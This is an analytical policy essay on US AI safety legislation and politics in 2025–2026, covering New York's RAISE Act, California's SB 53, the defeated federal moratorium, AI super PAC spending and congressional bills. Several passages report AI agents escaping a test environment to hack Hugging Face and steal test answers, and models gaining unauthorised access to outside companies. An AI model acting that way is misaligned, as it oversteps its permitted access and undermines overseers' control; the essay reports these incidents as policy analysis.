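Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science and once worked for the software company Palantir, so he needed less help with the technology than most legislators. He and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, before Wiener added similar duties to SB 53. Like SB 1047, it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain severe risks.

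Governor Kathy Hochul threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul's own explanation was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

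In negotiations, Bores and other legislators won back part of what Hochul wanted to remove, City & State New York (2025) reported. New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it soon afterwards, and Hochul did this on 19 December 2025. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

The final law mostly follows California's. It has no ban on risky releases, lower fines than the legislature wanted, and none of the outside audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts, according to MultiState. But companies must report incidents within 72 hours, as under SB 1047, and large developers pay for a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules, and *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that Hochul said in September 2026 that the state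 could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". New York might therefore adopt by regulation a requirement that California's governor refused to sign into law.

### How the laws have worked so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety plan required. OpenAI said it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not comment on possible investigations. Outside groups may do much of the checking, because the state expected its justice department to need only eight staff for the law.

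SB 53 faced a more serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Mission Local explains that the reporting rules cover a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and these agents were being evaluated at the time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

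Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is a reasonable reading, because the bill's duties applied before and during training, and it counted a model's unrequested actions as an incident if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. But OpenAI could have argued that stealing test answers was far from causing mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The bill's ban on risky models would not have helped, because it exempted reasonable evaluation. An auditor might have noticed that the test environment was insecure.

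The attack changed OpenAI's position more than the advocates had. The company had fought SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. In August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, welcomed the request but found the company's account of its earlier support "a little funny". The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether there was time to act on it.

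California did pass two laws on auditing, which Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029, and from then on only people on the register may carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills, and a software trade association opposed them. Rules about who may audit are weaker than SB 1047's requirement that every covered developer hire an auditor, but such a requirement would work only if there were qualified auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the texts were ready when the attack drew attention to the subject, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

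When California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, it relied on older laws, and it could probably have brought the case if SB 53 had never passed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes and accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that every major AI company had identified the same problem and that it had since strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

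New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers have been able to register since 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed their own, and a Republican, Sarah Lightner, introduced Michigan's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. In his signing statement for SB 53, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy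 Forum's *California's SB 53*. States have since copied it, though people who wanted audits and a ban on dangerous releases may regret that they didn't copy the earlier bill instead.

### What would have happened without the groups

Wiener would probably have carried some AI bill without the advocates. He represents the city where many AI companies are based, and he had published his outline before SB 1047 existed. It is less certain that he would have carried SB 1047 itself. Advocates may have influenced the outline too, and without them he might have settled for a simpler bill on deepfakes or hiring software.

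A letter from late 2024 gives some idea of what state legislators wanted when AI safety groups were not helping to write the text. About 60 legislators from more than 30 states signed it, including Bores and Bauer-Kahan, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published it. The signers agreed on privacy laws, on people's right to know when AI makes an important decision about them, and on human oversight. They listed dozens of AI laws from that year, mostly on deepfakes, discrimination and study committees. The letter mentions loss of control once, in a list of public worries that also includes electricity use. A letter with 60 signers will leave out unusual ideas, so some signers may have cared more about frontier models than it suggests. Still, the letter suggests that a law like SB 53 would have been unlikely without someone pushing for it.

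Bores's case is harder to judge. He had the training to write a frontier AI bill himself, and he proposed one within months of signing that letter. But he could also draw on SB 1047, which Californians had just spent most of a year amending and debating. If he did, some of the influence SB 1047's sponsors had in New York came from their work in California, and counting their meetings in Albany would understate it.

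It is also unclear whether SB 1047's failure helped. The case that it did is fairly strong in California, where each step led to the next. Newsom committed to finding an alternative when he vetoed the bill, his experts recommended disclosure, and Wiener put their recommendations into SB 53. SB 53 mainly required published plans, so it looked moderate after a bill that could have blocked releases. The Senate analysis lists nearly 50 supporters, including unions and the University of California, and only eight opponents, all business or trade associations. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed.

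On the other reading, SB 1047 led the industry to treat state AI safety laws as a threat. The New Republic describes SB 53 as immediately becoming "a top target in Washington", where companies and their allies have tried to override state AI laws, and AI money later went into defeating Bores's campaign for Congress. A bill limited to disclosure might have passed in 2024 with less of a fight. One former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 itself would have sped up state policy by about two years, but the employee was estimating the delay caused by the veto, not what a milder bill could have achieved.

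The first reading fits the California evidence better. Trade groups also opposed SB 53, so a milder bill in 2024 would still have faced opposition, and it would have reached Newsom without an expert report behind it. The second reading is stronger outside California. By the time Hochul had to decide on the RAISE Act, she could use California's weaker law as a substitute, and she did so to remove provisions that New York's legislators had passed. The California groups helped put frontier AI on the agenda in New York, but the compromise they accepted in California also made it easier for New York's governor to refuse anything stronger.

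## The fight over overriding state AI laws

In May 2025, while legislators in California and New York were working on their frontier AI laws, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Congress normally puts a federal law in place of the state laws it pre-empts, but this bill offered no replacement. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. AI safety groups opposed the ban, but so did governors, trade unions, evangelicals and the right-wing podcaster Steve Bannon, so it is hard to tell how much the safety groups influenced the vote.

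### How the ban got into the budget bill

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the proposed ban on state AI regulation to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who suggested a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. In early 2025, the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plans, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all asked for federal law to override state AI laws. OpenAI also wanted a national framework, but a "purely voluntary" one. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later promoted the ban in the House, said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

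Three months later the House voted to do that, by a margin of one. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and then said she hadn't known the ban was in it, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Most of the organised opposition also began after the vote.

The ban's supporters put it in a budget bill so that it could pass the Senate through a procedure called reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Under the Byrd rule, each provision of a reconciliation bill must affect the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian decides whether it does. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband grants in his committee's text of 5 June, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove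 AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

Many people in Washington expected the parliamentarian to reject this, but she accepted it. Jason Van Beek, a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute who had spent two decades as a Senate aide, told Obsolete he had "never seen that before". He had not expected to be fighting over pre-emption so soon.

A few days later the parliamentarian reopened the question, and Cruz's side narrowed the text. A state would now risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion broadband fund only if it accepted some of the new $500 million. California and New York could have turned down the new money and kept their AI laws. Poorer states would have found that harder. Montana's share of the broadband fund equalled 22 percent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York. By the time of the vote, the ban therefore threatened the frontier AI laws much less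 than the House version had.

### The coalition against it

The ban's opponents had little in common except the wish to stop it. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. The Markup (2025) adds the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Demand Progress, which campaigns on technology policy, organised opposition from more than 140 civil society groups.

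State officials mostly wanted to protect their own powers and laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican Texas state senator, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for two years. Conservative populists saw the ban as a favour to companies they already distrusted. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Bannon's show and asked viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

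The AI safety side included the Future of Life Institute, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, broke with most of the industry and called the ban "far too blunt an instrument".

Supporters of the ban included the White House's AI adviser and the commerce secretary, and they had a good deal of money. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the ban as the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. American Edge, a group funded by Meta, announced an advertising campaign costing at least $1 million. An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the ban had really come from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the larger companies wanted it but thought asking for it was greedy.

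Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so opponents of the ban needed four Republican votes to remove it, even if all 47 members on the Democratic side voted with them. Three would produce only a tie, and a tied amendment fails. In late June, Transformer listed six Republicans who had objected to the ban and two who were undecided. The objectors included Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

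### The deal that lasted a day

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The ban would last five years instead of ten and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or image. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn also agreed because she thought it would make Cruz more likely to advance her bill on children's online safety.

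That night LawAI published an analysis of the new text. It found that the exemptions probably wouldn't protect the laws they were meant for, because the text also required those laws not to place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have argued in court that a child-safety law failed this test. On Monday, advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. Bannon and Davis were reportedly calling Blackburn's office the same day, and Davis said he had urged President Trump to stay out of it.

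Late on Monday, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to delete the ban. The Senate voted shortly after four the next morning. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, but he opposed the whole budget bill, so his vote may have had little to do with AI.

The margin makes the opposition look much larger than it was, since the outcome depended on a handful of senators. Cruz voted to delete the ban once he could see that he had lost, and other Republicans had no reason to defend a measure that was going to fail and that their governors disliked.

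The ban might have failed without Blackburn. Hawley, Paul and Johnson had rebelled, and Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment, which makes four Republicans besides Blackburn. But Cruz told the Senate that "our deal would have passed easily", and the compromise might have satisfied some of the four. If the ban had survived the Senate, it would have gone back to the House, where Greene was threatening to vote against the bill, which had passed there by one vote. Van Beek expected her to come under "unbelievable pressure" to give in.

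### Which objections decided the vote

Senators who explained their opposition to the moratorium talked mostly about harms that states were already dealing with. Cantwell said that states could "fight robocalls, deepfakes and provide safe autonomous vehicle laws". Blackburn said on the Senate floor that states had passed laws to protect children and copyright, and Congress had not. The headline of her office's release, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), mentions Tennessee's "Creators & Kids". Axios (2025) reported that other Republican opponents thought their states had valuable AI laws and objected to putting broadband grants at risk.

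On the Senate floor, Cruz blamed "outside interests." According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, he listed China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader among those who hated the ban. He did not list the Republican governors and attorneys general who had done him more damage. A senator who has just lost has reasons to name his party's usual enemies, so his account is poor evidence of what changed Blackburn's mind.

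Among politicians, Greene, in the House, came closest to talking about loss of control. She wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, and that she would not vote for "the development of skynet and the rise of the machines", a reference to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. But in the sentence about Skynet, she was also defending states' rights.

Blackburn's deal is better evidence of her priorities than any speech. She was willing to accept a five-year ban on state AI laws if it spared laws on children and creators. That ban would still have covered frontier-model laws like California's and New York's, which suggests that protecting them was not what mattered to her. Transformer similarly called the result a victory more for groups opposed to big technology companies than for AI safety. Its editor bet that a ban covering only laws like SB 1047 would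 have passed.

### What AI safety groups added

The coalition could make its main arguments without AI safety groups. Governors could speak for states' rights, parents' groups for children, and Bannon for voters angry at Silicon Valley. A warning about extinction probably would not have persuaded Blackburn, and it might have made the opposition easier for Cruz to defeat.

Unlike the larger groups, LawAI told Blackburn that the deal failed by her own standards. It published its analysis within hours of the agreement, on the Sunday night before a Monday of voting. The attorneys general had far more lawyers and would probably have spotted the problem eventually, but perhaps only after the Senate had voted. Transformer gives safety groups "a lot of credit" and says Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the coalition-building of Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI.

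That may be right, but Bannon and Davis were calling on the same day, and a Tennessee Republican had more to fear from them than from a legal memo. The calls and the memo may also have worked together, since it is easier to give in to angry supporters with a respectable legal reason. Nobody outside Blackburn's office can say which mattered more. The safety groups probably added a modest amount of influence by reading the text quickly and passing what they found to people with more power.

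They gained more from the fight than they contributed to it. Within three months California enacted SB 53, and New York followed with its own law in December. Both states might have gone ahead anyway by refusing the broadband money, but their legislators would have had to defend giving it up.

### Attempts since the vote

Supporters of pre-emption tried again within months. In late 2025 the White House, technology companies and allied members of Congress pushed to put it into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Much as in June, they were trying to attach an unpopular measure to a bill that members could hardly reject. Jones reports in *Inside the AI power play that nearly slipped into the NDAA* that negotiators removed the measure by the end of a week of bargaining.

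In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But a president can't repeal a state law, so the order works only if judges agree with the administration or states give in. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, published in October 2026, describes Colorado as the test case.

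The White House then sent Congress a framework for federal legislation. In April 2026, Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* reported that the framework faced "an uphill climb" and that efforts to override state laws had "repeatedly failed".

The most serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2026, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act. It would have frozen only state laws on AI development, for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In return, it would have required audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

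This draft avoided the objection that had defeated the 2025 ban. A state law on how chatbots treat children concerns the use of AI, so it had a good chance of surviving. California's and New York's frontier laws concern development, so Congress would have suspended them. In exchange, AI safety advocates would have gained regular audits, which both states had dropped from their own bills. Whether that is a good trade depends on how strict the audits are and what happens after the three years end.

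Hardly anyone welcomed the bipartisan draft, which proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats opposed it, and an AI safety group said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed any general law overriding state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC in July that overriding them would be "the foundation of anything we do", but Democrats have since won control of both chambers, which they will take in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though she thinks a federal standard is possible.

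Democrats aren't opposed to pre-emption in principle. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC that both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing", which leaves room for pre-emption that comes with federal rules. Voters may accept pre-emption too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that, of 1,330 adults surveyed, 65 percent said government had done too little to regulate AI, and 52 percent wanted the federal government, not the states, to take the lead.

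### Money on both sides

After losing in the Senate, part of the industry turned to elections. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Public First, a rival network that supports stronger regulation, followed a few months later. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

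The table compares them. The totals raised come from the groups themselves. The spending figures come from CNBC and from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which both analyzed Federal Election Commission filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national standard | Stronger safeguards, with state laws kept unless a full federal law replaces them |
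| Known large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Anthropic ($20 million to a related nonprofit, not for use in elections); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Spent on candidates by the end of June | Over $24 million | $20 million |
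| Spent on Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The groups' own totals may be too high. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR report from June, says that Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million. That is about half the total the group gave in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The larger figure includes affiliated groups, which may explain much of the difference.

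Companies also pay for ordinary lobbying, which continues between elections. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company spent a combined $50.9 million on it in 2025, and most of that came from Meta and Google. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million and OpenAI spent $1.02 million. Anthropic's spending was more than four times what it had been a year earlier.

Public First can't easily be called an outside advocate. Its best-known funder is Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for customers and staff, and Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money, told Michigan Public that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition". Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, and it doesn't allow its donation to be used in elections, which separates it somewhat from the campaigns. But Public First can't tell a suspicious legislator that it takes no company money,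 as a group like Encode could in its early days.

### The Bores race

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and became Leading the Future's main target. An early advertisement against him warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. By then Leading the Future supported the final, weaker version of the RAISE Act, as it told CNBC, but it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger one.

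Public First spent nearly twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. Its spending on Bores was roughly three-quarters of everything it had spent on candidates by the end of June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, or 42 percent of what they spent on all the primaries. Including other groups, outside spending passed $40 million, more than in any other House primary that year.

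Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted to halt the building of data centres. Leading the Future failed if it hoped to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, but it may have succeeded if it wanted to punish a legislator for writing a strong bill. Even that is uncertain. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash against them brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an ally of Bores, and any candidate might rise from single digits with $15 million of support, but Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate the result.

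The same week, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won his state senate race. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had campaigned against AI super PACs. His race was much smaller than Bores's, but it shows that a Republican could defy the administration on AI regulation and still win.

### What the November results show

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to White's tracker, which Sataua cites. The PACs became much more cautious after June. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

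The industry's largest spending on such a race went to support a candidate who lost. American Mission, which is Leading the Future's Republican arm, and a group that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 percent. In Montana, American Mission spent about $590,000 supporting a Republican who conceded.

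Public First also had mixed results. It spent about $274,000 on Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator who held his seat in Nebraska, and about $857,000 on a Republican who lost in Florida to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Most Republicans supported by either network in close races lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Democrats won both chambers that year, so most of these Republicans would probably have lost even if neither network had existed.

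Win rates are even less informative, because a super PAC can raise its rate by supporting people who are going to win anyway. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and Bores was the only candidate backed by Public First who had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how safe races raised the win rate of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that AI donors took as a model. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White's widely quoted total of $250 million combines the two industries, and most of it was crypto money.

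The results also don't show what voters think about AI safety. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in Texas, American Mission paid for an advertisement that called a candidate a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned artificial intelligence. People who voted for him after seeing it were not endorsing light regulation. In South Carolina, the AI issue was data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan, but people can oppose data centres because of noise and higher electricity bills without having heard of loss of control over AI.

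Campaign money can also influence legislation without winning elections. A member like the invented Ellen Marsh might read about the $8.1 million spent against Bores and quietly drop her plan for a bill on frontier models, a decision that wouldn't show up in any election result. White told Michigan Public before the primary that a major purpose of the spending was to send this kind of message to other candidates. After Fairshake's 2024 campaign, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency, though other forces were also pushing for that law.

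The November losses probably made the threat less frightening. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million, and Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. A better test will come in 2027, when researchers can compare the AI votes of members who received the money with those of similar members who received none.

### Why blocking is easier than passing

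A federal bill usually has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and then past the president. If it has an independent 80 percent chance at each of these five steps, its chance of becoming law is about 33 percent. Supporters who make one step certain raise that to 41 percent, while opponents who make one step impossible reduce it to zero. Real steps aren't independent, since a popular bill does well at all of them, but opponents can still stop a bill by defeating it at any one step.

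Opponents of a proposal also don't have to agree on what they want instead. The Teamsters and the Heritage Foundation could both oppose the 2025 ban without discussing what AI law they would like. Supporters of a law have to agree on its text, and each clause may lose them an ally. The groups that defeated the ban have not united behind a federal AI law since.

The industry also benefits from the fact that blocking a law is easier than passing one. It needed to persuade only one governor to stop SB 1047, and a federal law on frontier AI would need 60 votes in the Senate. The 2025 fight was unusual because the companies were trying to pass a measure, but even then they needed only a simple majority, and they came close.

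Defence is therefore a good use of a small advocacy group's money. LawAI could make a difference in June 2025 because a large coalition already existed and lacked one specific thing at the time. A few lawyers who can read a bill overnight cost far less than a super PAC. But a successful defence only preserves existing laws. Supporters of pre-emption can try again each year and need only one win, so the lawyers have to be there each time.

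A small group also depends on larger allies who may settle early. Blackburn was ready to drop her opposition in exchange for protections for children and musicians. A future bill could give her supporters properly drafted versions of those protections while overriding every state law on frontier models. Safety groups would then have to defeat it with far fewer allies, or decide what federal rules they would accept in return for pre-emption. Brad Carson, who leads Public First's nonprofit, has already told CNBC that pre-emption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law.

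## Incidents, warnings from company staff and the response of Congress in 2026

In April 2026, few senior congressional staff expected a federal AI framework to pass before the end of that Congress. Over the following months, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and employees of a leading AI company warned publicly that the technology might kill everyone. By early December, members had written three serious bills on frontier AI, though none has become law. Advocates had been preparing for such a moment for years, so 2026 is the best test so far of how much their preparation helped.

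### New models and a voluntary order

The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, seem to have influenced at least one important legislator. Representative Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept a federal bill that overrode state AI laws. Lori Trahan eventually agreed, and wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). She may already have been close to agreeing, since LawAI describes months of intense negotiation before the two published their draft on 4 June, only about two months after the announcement.

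A few days before the draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Roll Call reported. The agencies had until 1 August to decide how the reviews would work, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A White House official said they met the deadline, but the administration didn't publish the result. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked to see it, and that a nonprofit called Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

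The order came before the summer's best-known incident, so the incident can't have caused it. Mythos is a more likely cause, because a government worried about hacking would want to examine models like it before release, regardless of its views on extinction risk. The White House still disliked strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

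### An escaped agent and two bills

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped containment during a security test and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Moran, a Texas Republican, had clearly described automated AI research at the China committee's hearing in 2025.

The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model does something risky that its developer didn't intend, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Companies would also have to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their models. Members of both parties wanted to write this scenario into federal law, although none of the 18 state committee reports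 published by 2025 had mentioned the very similar risk of an AI system pursuing its own goals.

Also on 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of part of their June draft. It had three sponsors from each party. The bill covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and would require them to report on their models and on safety incidents. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, those with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors.

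The incident gave some legislators a better argument for something they already wanted. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it when the sponsors announced the bill that week, but they can't have written such a detailed bill in two days. The file name of *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the official summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, contains the date 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure. Before that disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had proposed making companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. Afterwards he said the incident showed why this was needed.

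Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three further incidents since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. At about the same time, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. More than 1,100 people had signed by early August, and the total later passed 1,300, including chief executives and chief scientists. Rep. Whitesides's office said the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to that statement. The Act would have a federal centre track how far AI systems can develop their own successors.

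Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee that month (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares. He had worked at OpenAI before that. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" that their technology might kill everyone before 2030 or so. Current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Another, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen in the next few years.

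Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted the House to hold a special session on AI. Senator Mark Kelly, whom Kiri Wagstaff had advised, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up". Moran was more cautious, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for deliberate policymaking.

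These statements show that many members now took AI risk more seriously, or wanted voters to think they did, eight weeks before an election. They are poor evidence that members understood the risk. Solender described Congress as at the "concepts of a plan" stage, and a member can call for a special session on AI without being able to explain why anyone would lose control of the technology.

Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to one subject, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Most people Solender spoke to thought the idea had wide support. Some members disliked it because it might take work away from their own committees.

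The most sceptical Democrat in Solender's report, the senior Democrat on a House committee, said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that anyone who arrives with such extreme predictions "usually undermines their credibility". The lawmaker supported a select committee because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to spend time learning about AI when the panel could do that work.

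This is one person's reaction, but it is a real example of the harm that cautious advocates fear from blunt warnings. The comment about staff time also shows why explaining AI risk to every office may be a poor use of advocates' effort, since some legislators would rather rely on a trusted colleague who understands it.

### Republican leaders and the Pentagon

House Speaker Mike Johnson showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned to spend some of them on a data centre bill. Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

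Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as well-written tweets expressing fear of data centres and change. He thought competition and cooperation between companies and government could deal with the risks, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. His view may have been sincere, but he was not a neutral judge of Anthropic's staff. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic had sued, and Michael said at about the same time that his department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

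Republican leaders in the Senate were more active than Johnson. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to LaCasse, people familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill. On 10 September, Gold expected the senators to introduce it as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

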